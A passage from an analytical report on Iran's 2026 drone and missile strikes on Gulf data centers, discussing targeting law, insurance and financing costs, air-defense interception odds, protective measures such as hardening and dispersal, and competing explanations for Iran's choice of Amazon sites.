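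If the Yandex sites were military objectives, proportionality would depend mainly on indirect harm. Antoniuk (2026), in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*, reports no injuries at Sasovo and says that Yandex moved work to other facilities. Most of the known disruption, such as failed taxi apps and digital wallets, would count for little. But according to the Digital Economic Security Lab's *Data centre warfare* (2026), the outages also affected glucose monitors, which people with diabetes use to avoid dangerous changes in blood sugar. An injury from a failed monitor would count if Ukraine could have foreseen it. After the Sasovo outage, the medical risks of further strikes on Yandex were easier to foresee.

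A military contract at one data center does not make the company's other buildings lawful targets. Ukraine had earlier carried out 21 strikes on Wildberries, a large Russian online retailer. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* accepts that warehouses handling drone components could be lawful targets, but warns against treating the whole business as a lawful target. The same limit applies to Yandex and Amazon. The IRGC's threat against 18 companies therefore has no legal basis unless the IRGC can show that each site it attacks is a military objective.

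## Economic pressure, insurance and the cost of protection

The IRGC's threat against 18 American companies makes more sense as punishment than as a plan to disarm the United States. Punishment could help Iran even if every building it hit were used only for civilian work. For the punishment to work, damage to a few data centers has to convince investors and insurers that the Gulf is dangerous, and insurance and loans have to become so expensive that developers delay their projects. Gulf governments or American companies then have to press Washington to end the war, and Washington has to give in.

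By December 2026, investors and insurers had become more cautious, and some projects had probably fallen behind schedule. But much of the construction continued, and there is no public evidence that the strikes on data centers made any government more willing to accept Iran's terms.

### Perceived risk

Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* reports that in April Joe Dominguez, chief executive of the American power company Constellation, asked who would insure a $20 billion facility in the Middle East that a $5,000 drone could take out. Constellation sells electricity in the United States and gains when companies build data centers there, so Dominguez had a commercial reason to make the Gulf look dangerous. But Michael Deng, a technology analyst at Bloomberg, told Axios that the bet on the Gulf looked like a poor decision in hindsight. Daniel Benaim, a former US diplomat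 responsible for the Arabian Peninsula, called the war an "economic earthquake" for states that had marketed themselves as safe havens.

Investors were divided over data centers in the Gulf. In March 2026, Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* reported that investors expected businesses to spread their data over more locations, which would benefit Europe, while the UAE stayed active. Six months later, *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, by Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues, cited a consultant to data center operators in the region who described local investors as undeterred. Some foreign investors were "going ahead almost as intensely as before", and others were waiting.

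It is hard to say how much of this caution came from the strikes on Amazon, because investors would have seen more risk in the Gulf even if Iran had never hit a data center. Iran also attacked refineries, oil exports and tourist sites, and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* notes that the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Bahrain's credit. However, a government's credit depends on the whole economy.

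### Insurance and financing

Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war, so owners who want protection against missiles must buy separate war-risk cover. In August, CNN described insurance costs for data centers as "ballooning". Joe Macejak, who works on data centers at the insurance broker Marsh, told the network that some clients were thinking twice about their projects and some insurers were not comfortable with certain risks. He gave no prices or number of refusals, so the size of the change is unclear from his remarks.

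War is only one of the reasons insurers are wary. *Data centers have an insurance problem* (McDonnell, 2026) lists skeptical insurers alongside hardware shortages, angry neighbors and permitting delays as obstacles for developers in general. Insurers particularly dislike having many expensive buildings in one place, because a single event, such as a tornado in the United States, can then produce many claims. *AI data center boom is concentrating risks brokers haven't fully mapped* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the broker Howden found that 20 American locations accounted for about 80 percent of the data center floor space hit by severe tornadoes and hailstorms in ten years. Insurers still want the business. Four months into the war, *Boom in Hyperscale Data Centers Puts Re/Insurers to the Test* (Delpuech, 2026) called large data center campuses a growth opportunity for the industry.

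Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) gives the best public estimate of what the war adds to costs, using a financial model that two of its authors built. They assume that the war delays construction by six months, raises building costs other than computer equipment by 10 percent, and adds a yearly war insurance premium of 0.5 percent of the capital cost. Under those assumptions, a data center in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States, partly because it would take longer to connect. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data center took about 22 months in the UAE and about two years in the United States, so a six-month delay would make the UAE about four months slower.

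For the $30 billion Stargate UAE, a premium of 0.5 percent would be $150 million a year. Before its own expenses, an insurer charging that much would break even if the yearly chance of losing the whole site were 1 in 200, or the chance of losing a tenth of it were 1 in 20. In a year of heavy fighting, the chance of losing a tenth could well be 1 in 5, and the insurer would have to charge 2 percent, or $600 million, to break even. The paper calls its assumptions relatively conservative, which seems right for a country under attack. If the war ended and insurers expected a lasting peace, 0.5 percent might be too high.

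An owner without war insurance is unlikely to recover its losses from the host government. Leeds Beckett University's *Investor Compensation for Amazon Data Centre Strikes in the Iran War* explains that under a US-Bahrain investment treaty, Bahrain would owe Amazon compensation only if its own forces or authorities had taken the property or destroyed it unnecessarily. If Bahrain chose to compensate other companies for war damage, it would have to treat Amazon equally well. The United States has no such treaty with the UAE.

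Companies can also divide some of the risk between themselves by contract. Law360's *How Iran War Is Complicating Middle East Data Center Deals* finds that investment has continued, but that negotiators are examining force majeure clauses much more closely. These clauses excuse a party from its obligations when an extraordinary event makes them impossible to meet. A tenant wants to be able to stop paying rent if a missile closes the building, while the landlord's bank wants the rent to continue, and the side that concedes bears the loss.

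Many business policies pay for lost income only after physical damage, so the customers of a damaged data center may not be covered. A bank in Dubai whose app failed in March, for example, may have had no damage of its own. Regulators have not settled who pays when a facility goes offline, according to Wood (2026), in *The data center risk that rarely triggers a damage-based policy*. MEPEI's *Navigating AI in the Gulf* reports that few Gulf companies have cyber insurance, and such policies often exclude war too.

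The Gulf can still raise money despite more expensive insurance. In July, Abu Dhabi's MGX raised $49 billion for AI deals, one of the largest funds of its kind, although it can spend that money outside the Gulf. Humain is a better test because it was seeking money specifically for data centers in Saudi Arabia. Fattah and colleagues report that in early September it was planning to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors. The amount foreign investors contribute, and the interest rate or share of the profits they get in return, would show how they now price the risk.

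### Signs of delay

The most prominent sign of delay is OpenAI's unsigned lease in Abu Dhabi. When the campus was unveiled in May 2025, officials said OpenAI would be its first tenant and eventually take 20 percent of its capacity, or 1 gigawatt. In mid-September 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI still hadn't signed and that the deal appeared to have stalled. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* repeated the Journal's report two days later without independent confirmation. There was still no public report of a signing by early December. OpenAI has said only that it is making "good progress" in the UAE.

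The strikes probably made OpenAI more hesitant, but the war may not be the main reason for its hesitation. OpenAI has also pulled back from Stargate sites in other countries and dropped the Stargate name from newer projects, which suggests its plans abroad had changed more generally. Chips were another obstacle. Until the United States loosened its export rules in July, G42 had received only a "first batch" of the promised processors, and a tenant has little reason to commit to a building that may stand half empty.

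Some customers looked for capacity outside the Gulf. Atalan reports that Indian data center companies received inquiries for up to 500 megawatts within a couple of weeks, and that AWS and Microsoft were exploring ways to move work from the Gulf to India and Singapore. The Indian inquiries equal half of Stargate UAE's planned capacity, but they may overstate demand, because one customer might ask five companies for a price and sign with one or none. Atalan expects the war to cause delay and diversification rather than abandonment.

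Losing staff could also slow the Gulf down for longer than damage to buildings. Only about 15 percent of the UAE's AI specialists were educated there, according to a workforce report that Just Security cites, compared with more than 90 percent in Israel. Workers who moved to Dubai for a job can leave more easily than people with family and property in the UAE.

### Signs of persistence

Telecompaper reports that Khazna, G42's data center company, had finished the first two buildings of the Abu Dhabi campus by early December and was preparing to start the next phase. Engineers are now testing the buildings' power, cooling and computers before customers move in. OpenAI had expected this first 200 megawatts to start operating in 2026, so the war has delayed it by a few months at most, unless the tests go badly. Khazna is also about to deliver a 100-megawatt AI data center in the emirate of Ajman,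 according to *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026).

Khazna's progress shows that a Gulf state can keep building during a war, but it is weaker evidence of whether anyone would start a new project there. The UAE had committed to the first phase before the war, and abandoning half-finished buildings would have wasted the money already spent. New commitments are better evidence. MEED's *UAE firm plans 200MW AI data centre campus in Al-Ain* (2026) reports that Centix Global AI has signed a framework agreement for a new campus, though such agreements often leave the price and timetable open.

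Amazon lost more to the strikes than any other American company, but it still plans to invest in the region. In early September it announced that it would provide up to 50 megawatts in a new AI zone in Saudi Arabia by 2028. That is only a twentieth of Stargate UAE's planned capacity, and Saudi Arabia is also within range of Iranian missiles. Microsoft, which Iran had also threatened, confirmed at about the same time that its Saudi cloud region would open to customers in November.

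Governments and investors have often expressed confidence. A week after the first strikes, the investment firm Brookfield confirmed that its $20 billion venture with Qatar would go ahead. The UAE government said there was "no change" to its investment priorities, and in May its ambassador in Washington, Yousef al-Otaiba, said, "we are not hedging, we are not diversifying, we're doubling down". There is no public report that Brookfield has since withdrawn, but it gave its assurance before anyone knew that fighting would resume in July. Officials also have a strong reason to sound confident, because any sign of doubt would make lenders more nervous.

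Soliman gives the fullest argument that the Gulf's plans will survive, based on its capital, energy and location. Capital is the most convincing of these reasons. Gulf sovereign funds can wait decades for a return, so they can keep paying for construction when an ordinary investor would stop. The governor of Saudi Arabia's fund said it measured returns "not in quarters, but in decades". If Just Security's estimate is right, a fund that builds in the UAE is accepting a lower return than it could earn in the United States, and the Gulf treasury bears the cost of Iran's pressure.

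Energy is a less secure advantage. The strikes on data centers did not change the price of electricity, but Soliman concedes that Iranian attacks on Gulf power plants could. Soliman compares the Gulf's location with that of Virginia, which is far slower to reach from South Asia. But a customer who fears Iranian missiles is more likely to choose Mumbai, which is closer to Indian users than the Gulf is.

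Soliman also argues that threats can strengthen an industry, citing Taiwan, whose chip industry grew under decades of Chinese threats, and Ukraine, whose arms industry grew under Russian bombing. Neither is a close match. China has not bombed Taiwan's chip factories, and arms companies went to Ukraine because the war created demand for their products, whereas a data center that serves online shoppers gains nothing from being near a war. Soliman's *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf’s AI Ambitions* (2026) again opposed moving AI work out of the region. It was published in July, five days before Iran fired cruise missiles at Amazon's site in Bahrain.

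Gulf governments can fund data centers if nervous investors pull out, but the projects would still need tenants. Winston Ma, a New York University professor who invests in AI, told Fattah and colleagues that without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies, the largest projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers".

### Whether any government changed its policy

Washington changed one relevant policy during the war, but in a direction Iran cannot have wanted. On July 14 the Commerce Department moved the UAE into the same export category as longstanding NATO allies, which allows companies such as G42 to buy advanced AI chips without asking permission each time. According to Just Security, officials probably wanted to revive AI investment and reward a vocal supporter in the war. It adds that President Trump's family has financial ties to G42's royal owner through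 a cryptocurrency firm. If reviving investment was an important motive, Iran's attacks helped bring Gulf AI closer to the United States.

The United States agreed to a ceasefire in the spring and a memorandum in June, but there is no sign that data centers had much to do with either. The disruption in the Strait of Hormuz raised oil prices, which hurt voters and businesses far more than the loss of two Amazon regions did. US forces resumed bombing Iran in July, so whatever economic pressure there was did not prevent further fighting.

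American technology companies have said little in public about the war, and none is known to have asked the US government to end it, though some may have done so privately. According to Just Security, Emirati leaders were expressing growing frustration with the United States at the start of the summer, but the article mentions this together with the stalled chip exports. A government that complains about getting too few American chips wants closer ties with the United States, which is the opposite of what Iran was trying to achieve.

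The pressure failed partly because it fell mostly on people who could not stop the war. Amazon could move most customers to other regions, and Gulf funds could absorb higher costs. The Gulf governments had an interest in peace, but the attacks also made them more dependent on American air defenses, which left them poorly placed to threaten Washington. Pape's study of bombing campaigns similarly found that governments seldom gave in because an enemy was hurting civilians.

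The attacks changed how the UAE plans to build. On September 11, Reuters reported that the UAE was revising its plans for the 5-gigawatt campus, citing six people familiar with the matter (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Four of them said it would now probably be a network of data centers across the country instead of a single ten-square-mile site. Officials began the review soon after Iran started firing at its neighbors, so the link to the attacks is fairly clear.

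*UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) and other accounts of the plan rely on the Reuters report, so they do not independently confirm it. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the details. Reuters could not establish how close the UAE was to a final decision, or how the changes would affect the project's cost and schedule. If the UAE goes ahead, Iran will have made the campus more expensive but also harder to destroy.

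### How many drones get through

The case for building data centers in the Gulf depends partly on the region's air defenses. According to Soliman, Iran launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones in the war up to May 6, and 150 of the missiles and 253 of the drones hit something. About 93 percent of the missiles and 95 percent of the drones failed to get through, from which Soliman concludes that defending AI data centers is "eminently feasible".

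Soliman does not say which countries these figures cover or who compiled them. They probably cover more than the UAE, whose own count by March 23 was far lower. Soliman uses them as evidence about Gulf defenses but describes them as Iran's launches "over the course of the war", which could include launches at Israel. MEPEI writes that Gulf defenses intercepted roughly three times the volume aimed at Israel. If that ratio is right and the figures cover both the Gulf and Israel, Israel would account for about a quarter of the total.

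The figures may also be too favorable. DW reports that the investigative group Bellingcat found evidence that UAE authorities repeatedly downplayed or distorted the impact of Iranian drone strikes. A drone that crashes in the desert because its engine fails also counts as a success for the defense, and an intercepted drone can still cause harm, as when shrapnel from an interception slightly damaged an Oracle building in Dubai.

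Even if the figures are accurate, a 95 percent success rate protects a single site less than it seems to. Suppose Iran sends 20 drones at one data center and the defense has the same, independent chance of stopping each one. If q is that chance and n is the number of drones, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − qⁿ. With n at 20 and q at 95.14 percent, the exact rate for drones in Soliman's figures, this is about 63 percent. To cut it to 10 percent, the defense would have to stop about 99.5 percent of the drones, letting through only one in 190 instead of about one in 21.

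| Share of drones stopped | 5 drones | 20 drones | 50 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95.1% | 22% | 63% | 92% |
| 99% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 99.5% | 2% | 10% | 22% |

*Chance that at least one drone gets through.*

The risk also grows with repeated raids. A site with a 10 percent chance of being hit in each raid has a 41 percent chance of being hit at least once over five raids. If the authorities missed or concealed half of the drones that got through, the true risk from a single raid of 20 drones would be 87 percent instead of 63 percent.

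The calculation assumes that each drone's chance of getting through is independent of the others, which is unlikely. Drones in one raid face the same radar, crews and supply of interceptors. A defense could stop 99 percent of drones on nine nights out of ten but run short of interceptors on the tenth and stop only 60 percent. Its average would still be about 95 percent. The chance of at least one drone getting through on a given night falls to about 26 percent, but on the bad night about eight of the 20 drones get through. An owner who can repair one damaged hall but not eight might prefer a defense that stops 95 percent every night.

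The other important assumption is that a national average applies to one site. A data center next to a well-defended air base may be safer than the average, while one on the edge of a town may have almost no protection. The average also doesn't account for drones that get past the defenses but miss, so 63 percent is closer to an upper limit on the chance of damage, if the average is right for the site.

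### The price of a drone and the price of a hit

Dominguez exaggerates the attacker's advantage by comparing a $5,000 drone with a $20 billion facility, a ratio of one to 4 million. The Shahed drones that Iran used against Amazon cost between $20,000 and $50,000 each, according to most published estimates. Air defenses would stop most of them, so Iran would have to send about 47 to have a 90 percent chance of getting one through. At $50,000 each, those would cost about $2.4 million. A single drone would not destroy a whole campus. If it ruined 1 percent of a $20 billion site, the loss would be $200 million.

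That figure is still about 85 times what the attacker spent, and it excludes business lost during repairs. But the damage benefits Iran only if it achieves something. A government that spends $2.4 million to destroy $200 million of Amazon's property and gets no concession in return has lost $2.4 million and given its enemies another reason to attack.

### Air defense

Soliman writes that the Gulf states could defend data centers from air attack with the national systems that already protect cities, power plants and bases, or give each large data center its own defenses. MEPEI reports that during the war, Gulf air defenses gave data centers the same protection as energy sites.

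A company pays nothing directly for national air defense, because the government buys the radars and interceptors. But every interceptor that protects a data center is unavailable for something else, and defending a whole country usually costs more than defending a few points in it. Soliman warns that the national approach is also riskier if the coverage has gaps.

A dedicated system would give a site a second chance to stop whatever gets past the national one. To cut the risk to 10 percent in the example of 20 drones, it would have to stop about 89 percent of those that got past the national system. If it stopped only half, the risk would still be 39 percent.

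No public price exists for protecting a Gulf data center this way, but a rough calculation shows how much it could be worth. Assume that a $20 billion site faces one raid of 20 drones a year, that every drone that gets through hits the site, and that each hit costs $200 million. National defenses alone would leave an expected loss of about $194 million a year. A second layer that raised the share of drones stopped to 99.5 percent would reduce this to about $21 million, so the owner could justify spending up to $173 million a year on it. If such a raid came only once in ten years, the owner could justify up to $17 million a year.

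Soliman asks whether a 50-megawatt facility deserves as much protection as a 5-gigawatt cluster. One way to answer is to compare the value of defending each, which depends on how often an enemy is likely to attack and how much each hit would destroy. Both are probably greater at the larger site.

Three of Reuters' sources said that the UAE was adding drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming equipment to its new design. They did not say who would pay. Because the ruling family controls G42, it may not matter much in Abu Dhabi whether the company or the state pays, but it would matter a great deal to an American company building with its own money. Dedicated defenses also create a legal problem, because an air defense battery is a military objective, and placing one beside a civilian data center gives the enemy a lawful reason to fire near the center.

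### Walls and tunnels

Integrated Security Systems, a company that sells blast-proof panels, estimates that hardening a data center against explosions, with measures such as perimeter walls and protection for servers, adds about 5 to 7 percent to its cost. For a $30 billion project, that would be $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion. The true figure could be far lower, because the estimate may cover only the building, and chips account for much of the cost of an AI site. The company also has an interest in making protection look affordable.

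Philip Wray of the insurer MSIG USA is more pessimistic. He told CNN that little can be done to harden data centers against bombs and drones. The type of weapon helps reconcile the two views. A wall can stop fragments from a drone that explodes nearby, which is how Amazon says its Bahrain site was damaged in March, but it would do much less against a direct hit from a cruise missile. Satellite images in July showed damage to two Amazon data centers in Bahrain after Iran said it had attacked them with missiles.

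Some of the most useful changes may be modest ones. Power cuts and water added to the damage at Amazon's sites. Atalan recommends stronger fire suppression, hardened power and cooling systems, and protected fiber routes. One of Reuters' sources said the UAE was likely to add backup power and cooling as well as blast-resistant concrete. These measures also help against ordinary accidents, so owners benefit from the spending even if no one attacks again.

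Burying data centers protects them much better from explosions. The UAE is considering putting some of its data centers underground and building those with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. Companies in the United States, China and Europe have already put data centers in disused mines, caves and Cold War bunkers. Most of the UAE is flat desert, so the mountain sites would have to be in the north and northeast, in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah.

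No one has published a cost for burying a data center, and heat will make it difficult to do. Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center becomes heat, so a 1-gigawatt site has to get rid of about 1 gigawatt of it. Rock can protect the servers, but the equipment that releases the heat has to be in the open air, and the power lines have to come in from outside. An attacker could shut the site down by destroying the cooling equipment, without damaging the chips. Burial therefore makes the most sense for a small facility with irreplaceable data, and the least for a huge one that mainly answers users' requests.

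### Dispersal

Dispersal means dividing the computers among several sites. Suppose the UAE splits 1 gigawatt of capacity equally among five sites, each with the same air defenses, and Iran sends four drones at each. The chance that at least one drone gets through is still 63 percent, because Iran still sends 20 drones in total. But each site has only an 18 percent chance of being hit, and the chance that all five are hit in the same raid is about 1 in 5,000. If Iran sends all 20 drones at one site instead, it puts only a fifth of the capacity at risk.

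Spreading computing across several sites offers protection but reduces efficiency. Five sites need five sets of backup equipment and five teams of guards, and giving each its own air defenses would cost up to five times as much as defending a single site. Dispersal also suits inference better than training, which needs many chips working together.

It is also too late for the UAE to disperse the campus's first phase, which is nearly ready. Reuters' sources expect it to stay where it is, with some added protection against air attack. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran targeted during the war. The base's air defenses may help protect the campus, but drones aimed at the base, or falling debris, could also hit it. The location became public in April, when Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the site.

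Every site in the UAE is within range of Iran, so spreading data centers across the country protects against a few hits but not against a long campaign. Atalan proposes that the Gulf states provide backup capacity for one another and also reserve capacity in places such as India, Singapore, Turkey and Europe. Backup within the Gulf offers limited protection, since Iran attacked the UAE and Bahrain on the same day. Capacity farther away is safer, but users would depend on undersea cables, and those that connect the Gulf to South Asia and Africa pass through the Strait of Hormuz and the Red Sea.

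Gulf investors are already putting some of their money abroad. MGX, an Emirati fund, recently increased its investment in a data center near Paris that will serve the French AI company Mistral. The fund can earn a return on that site whatever happens in Abu Dhabi, but a site in France does not give the UAE the leverage it hoped to gain from a campus at home.

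## What the choice of targets shows about the attacker's view of AI

Iran's attacks on data centers won it no concessions, but that does not show why it chose them, because it may have had a poor plan for damaging American AI or no particular plan for AI at all. Analysts and Iranian officials have offered four main explanations for the choice, which differ on whether Iran considers AI especially worth attacking.

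### Four explanations

The military explanation is that Iran sees AI as part of its enemies' fighting power. The IRGC pointed to the data centers' military role. In CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, Emily Harding calls the attacks a "strategic decision" and argues that armed forces increasingly depend on technology companies. Responsible Statecraft sees a military logic in Washington's chip deals with the Gulf and thinks Iran chose its targets accordingly. In *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026), Zachary Kallenborn of King's College London expects more such attacks if data centers become hubs for military information, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expects more as AI becomes more significant. These forecasts are about attackers in general, so they are only indirect evidence of what Iran believed in March.

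The economic explanation is that Iran targets data centers because it sees them as the Gulf's future and the Gulf's tie to Washington. Soliman argues that Tehran understood their place in the Gulf's post-oil economy and wanted to make investors nervous. Elisa Ewers of the Council on Foreign Relations told Axios that Iran's threats go to "the heart of the U.S.-Gulf relationship". She sees a clash between the "1979 paradigm", named for the year of Iran's Islamic Revolution, and the paradigm of Vision 2030, Saudi Arabia's plan to diversify its economy.

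Andreas Krieg, a security scholar at King's College London, makes a similar argument in an Al Jazeera article republished by Dominican Republic Post. He says Iran has identified a new category of infrastructure that connects the Gulf's diversification to American technological power. The Chinese newspaper Global Times reports in *伊朗警告* (2026) that Krieg thinks Iran is also addressing Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and Doha, hoping they will talk Washington out of another attack. Krieg was commenting on Mohsen Rezaei's threat in October, so his comments are better evidence of Iran's thinking in the fall than in March.

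Dennis Murphy offers the opportunity explanation in an updated article on Georgia Tech's website. Commercial data centers are large, fairly fragile and have no air defenses of their own, so Iran may have hit them "because they could be hit". Murphy treats this as one possibility, and also suggests that Iran wanted to punish the UAE for its ties to the United States or rattle the world economy.

The retaliation explanation comes mainly from Iran, which described its attacks on data centers and American businesses in the Gulf as a response to US attacks on Iranian civilian sites, according to Al Jazeera. If retaliation was the only motive, Iran needed a valuable American target within reach, and the target's connection to AI mattered little.

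RUSI's Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia think Iran may have wanted to impose costs, affect or learn about military capabilities, and disrupt daily life all at once, or simply to show what it could do. They add that Iran had a reason to prefer an American company to any other foreign one, because big technology companies drive the US stock market. A mixture of motives is plausible. A commander ordered to answer a US strike might choose Amazon because it is American and a particular building because it was undefended. But a mixture of motives can explain almost any attack, so it is still worth asking which one mattered most.

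### What each explanation predicts

The analysts did not set out predictions in this form, but their arguments imply different patterns of attack.

| Explanation | Site | Weapon | Timing | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military | Sites that run AI or other software for enemy forces | Whatever is most likely to disable the site | When enemy operations depend on the site | After repairs, until the military work stops |
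| Economic | Famous American projects, above all AI campuses | Anything that makes news | Before large investments or during negotiations | From time to time, even against a ruined site |
| Opportunity | Large undefended buildings, whoever owns them | Cheap drones | Any day of fighting | Rarely, once a site is offline |
| Retaliation | Something like what Iran has just lost, or anything American | In proportion to the attack it answers | Soon after a specific attack | After each new provocation |

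### Which sites Iran chose

Data centers were clearly not the main target of Iran's campaign, which also hit airports and hotels. Murphy counts four hits on data centers by early April, three on March 1 and one in Bahrain on April 1. That is about 1 percent of the 403 impacts in Soliman's figures, which run to May 6 and may include Israel. But data centers are also a small share of the Gulf sites an attacker might want to hit, so the low figure does not show that Iran thought them unimportant.

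The owners of the sites are more informative. Responsible Statecraft points out that Iran did not target Chinese data centers in the Gulf, which it might have done if it had wanted only an easy target. This is weak evidence that Iran chose sites by their owners, because RUSI describes the Chinese presence as smaller. If Chinese companies owned a tenth of the vulnerable sites, four random hits would miss all of them about 66 percent of the time.

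A comparison with Khazna, the Emirati company that operates most of the UAE's data centers, is stronger evidence that Amazon's sites were not hit by chance. Both of the data centers that drones struck directly in the UAE on March 1 were Amazon's. If Amazon used a fifth of the country's large data centers, two random hits would both land on Amazon only 4 percent of the time. Amazon's true share is unknown, and it may rent some of its space from other companies, but Iran was probably targeting Amazon rather than any large building.

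Iran damaged general cloud sites but only threatened Stargate UAE, the region's most advanced AI site, so it may not have been seeking out the most advanced AI. According to Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026), the IRGC's Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari said on April 3 that Iran would strike the campus if President Trump carried out a threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants. Iran's military headquarters had made a broader threat on March 22. According to ISW's *Iran Update Evening Special Report* (2026), it said it would target companies in the region with American shareholders, amid warnings about what would follow an attack on Iranian power plants.

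Iran seems to have reserved an attack on Stargate UAE as retaliation for something worse than the bombing it was already suffering. This is some of the best evidence that Iranian commanders considered an AI campus especially valuable. Holding back also fits Schelling's account of coercion, since a threat to destroy something gives the enemy a reason for restraint only while the thing is still standing. But a simpler reading is that an attack on the unfinished campus would not have interrupted any service, the site was near a defended air base, and threatening it in a video cost Iran almost nothing.

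Iran's published target lists are less selective than one would expect from a state that wanted to destroy computing power. In Harding's breakdown of the March list, IBM had six of the 29 sites, more than any other company, although it is no longer among the leading AI developers. Amazon and Microsoft had five each, Google four, and Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir three each.

*'Enemy technology infrastructure'* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the stated reason for most of the choices on the list was AI development or the coordination of regional cloud services. Only four offices, belonging to Oracle, IBM and Google, were listed for allegedly supplying infrastructure to military bodies. The stated reasons support the idea that Iran was thinking about AI. However, the list included offices such as Palantir's in Tel Aviv, and an office contains employees rather than thousands of AI chips.

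The list of 18 companies was broader still. Capacity's *Iran’s IRGC lists US tech firms as ‘potential targets’* (2026) reports that it included Tesla and HP, neither of which is a major cloud provider. G42 appeared to be the only non-American company on it, though Responsible Statecraft counts two. G42's inclusion supports the economic explanation, because it is the company that most clearly ties Abu Dhabi's plans to American AI. The rest of the list looks more like a selection of famous American technology brands than of important computing sites.

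### Timing

The attacks on Amazon came soon after US or Israeli strikes, as would be expected if they were retaliation. The first came the day after the bombing of Iran began. The Saudi newspaper Okaz presents the threats of March 11, including the list of 29 sites, as a response to the strike on an Iranian bank in Tehran.

The IRGC was more explicit on March 31, when it announced that "for every assassination, an American company will be destroyed" and said attacks could begin at 8 p.m. Tehran time the next day, according to Quartz. A drone hit Amazon's site in Bahrain on April 1. The IRGC said the attack was a response to strikes on Iranians that day, according to China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026). In July, the IRGC attacked Amazon the day after the US strike on Darkhovin.

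The timing is weaker evidence than it seems. The United States and Israel were bombing Iran so often that almost anything Iran did in these weeks would have come within a day or two of a strike, and the IRGC could decide afterward which strike to name.

Iran also did not attack the same kinds of targets it had lost. It responded to a strike on a bank by listing technology companies as targets, and to killings and damage to a nuclear plant by attacking a cloud provider. The March 1 strikes cannot have been a response to the missile strike on Bank Sepah, which happened ten days later. They could still have been retaliation in a looser sense, since bombing on the first day of the war had killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

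The IRGC also changed how it described its attacks. It called the April attack its "first action" against American and Israeli "espionage" companies, although it had already claimed the March attacks on Amazon. It may have regarded the March attacks as a separate operation, or found a new justification for hitting a target it already knew how to hit. The other targets it claimed in the April announcement included two steel companies in Abu Dhabi and an aluminum plant in Bahrain. These targets suggest that Iran wanted to damage businesses it associated with its enemies, whether or not they had anything to do with AI.

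### Cruise missiles and repeated attacks

Iran attacked Amazon in Bahrain at least three times if the damage on March 1 came from a drone aimed at the site. The July attack is the hardest to explain as opportunism, because Iran fired cruise missiles, which generally cost far more than Shahed drones, at a cloud region that had been offline since April. The attack also looks deliberate, because one missile might have strayed into a data center, but satellite images showed damage at two.

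The use of an expensive weapon may be weaker evidence of Amazon's importance than it seems. *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (Kamiar, 2026) reports that the IRGC said it had also targeted US air defense systems and radars in Muharraq and Riffa in the same attack. If Iran was already preparing missiles for defended military sites, it could have added Amazon without much extra planning. But it could not fire those same missiles at radars, so somebody in the IRGC thought the data centers were worth using them on.

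### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much the July strike should change someone's mind. It multiplies the starting probability of each explanation by the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation is true, then rescales the results so they add to 100 percent.

Suppose the four explanations are equally likely at first, at 25 percent each, and the chance of a repeat missile strike on a damaged site is 40 percent under the military, economic and retaliation explanations. Under the opportunity explanation it is 10 percent, because an attacker looking for easy targets has little reason to use missiles on a building that is already out of service. The chance is still above zero because Iran already had the coordinates and knew the site was vulnerable. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

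| Explanation | Before | Chance of the strike | Before × chance | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 25% | 40% | 10% | 31% |
| Economic | 25% | 40% | 10% | 31% |
| Opportunity | 25% | 10% | 2.5% | 8% |
| Retaliation | 25% | 40% | 10% | 31% |

The opportunity explanation falls from 25 percent to about 8 percent, and the other three each rise from 25 percent to about 31 percent. The strike therefore counts against the idea that Iran chose Amazon only because it was easy to hit. It doesn't help choose between the other three explanations, because the example assumes the strike was equally likely under each.

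The choice of targets is also poor evidence that Iran values AI itself. Of the four explanations, only the military one assumes that Iran fears what AI can do, and its probability rises only from 25 to 31 percent. The economic explanation requires Iran to care about American investment in the Gulf, which could just as well be in hotels or ports, and retaliation requires only a target that Americans value.

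The result depends on the inputs. If knowing the coordinates raised the chance of a repeat strike under the opportunity explanation to 30 percent, the probability of that explanation would fall only to 20 percent. The chance of a repeat strike under the military explanation is probably less than 40 percent, because the region was offline and had no service left to interrupt. If that chance is 20 percent and the other inputs stay as in the table, the probability of the military explanation falls to about 18 percent, while the economic and retaliation explanations rise to about 36 percent each.

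RUSI is probably right that the explanations can combine, but the example also treats them as mutually exclusive and applies a single one to every attack. Iran could have hit Amazon in March because its data centers were easy to hit, and again in July because Amazon had by then become a familiar symbol.

### How Iranian officials describe AI

Iranian officials have described AI both as a weapon and as a source of American wealth. In the spring, the IRGC emphasized its use as a weapon. bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026) quotes its March 31 statement, which called American information technology and AI companies "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets". This is the clearest Iranian statement in favor of the military explanation, but it also makes that explanation hard to separate from retaliation,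 because the IRGC was accusing the companies of taking part in the killings it wanted to avenge.

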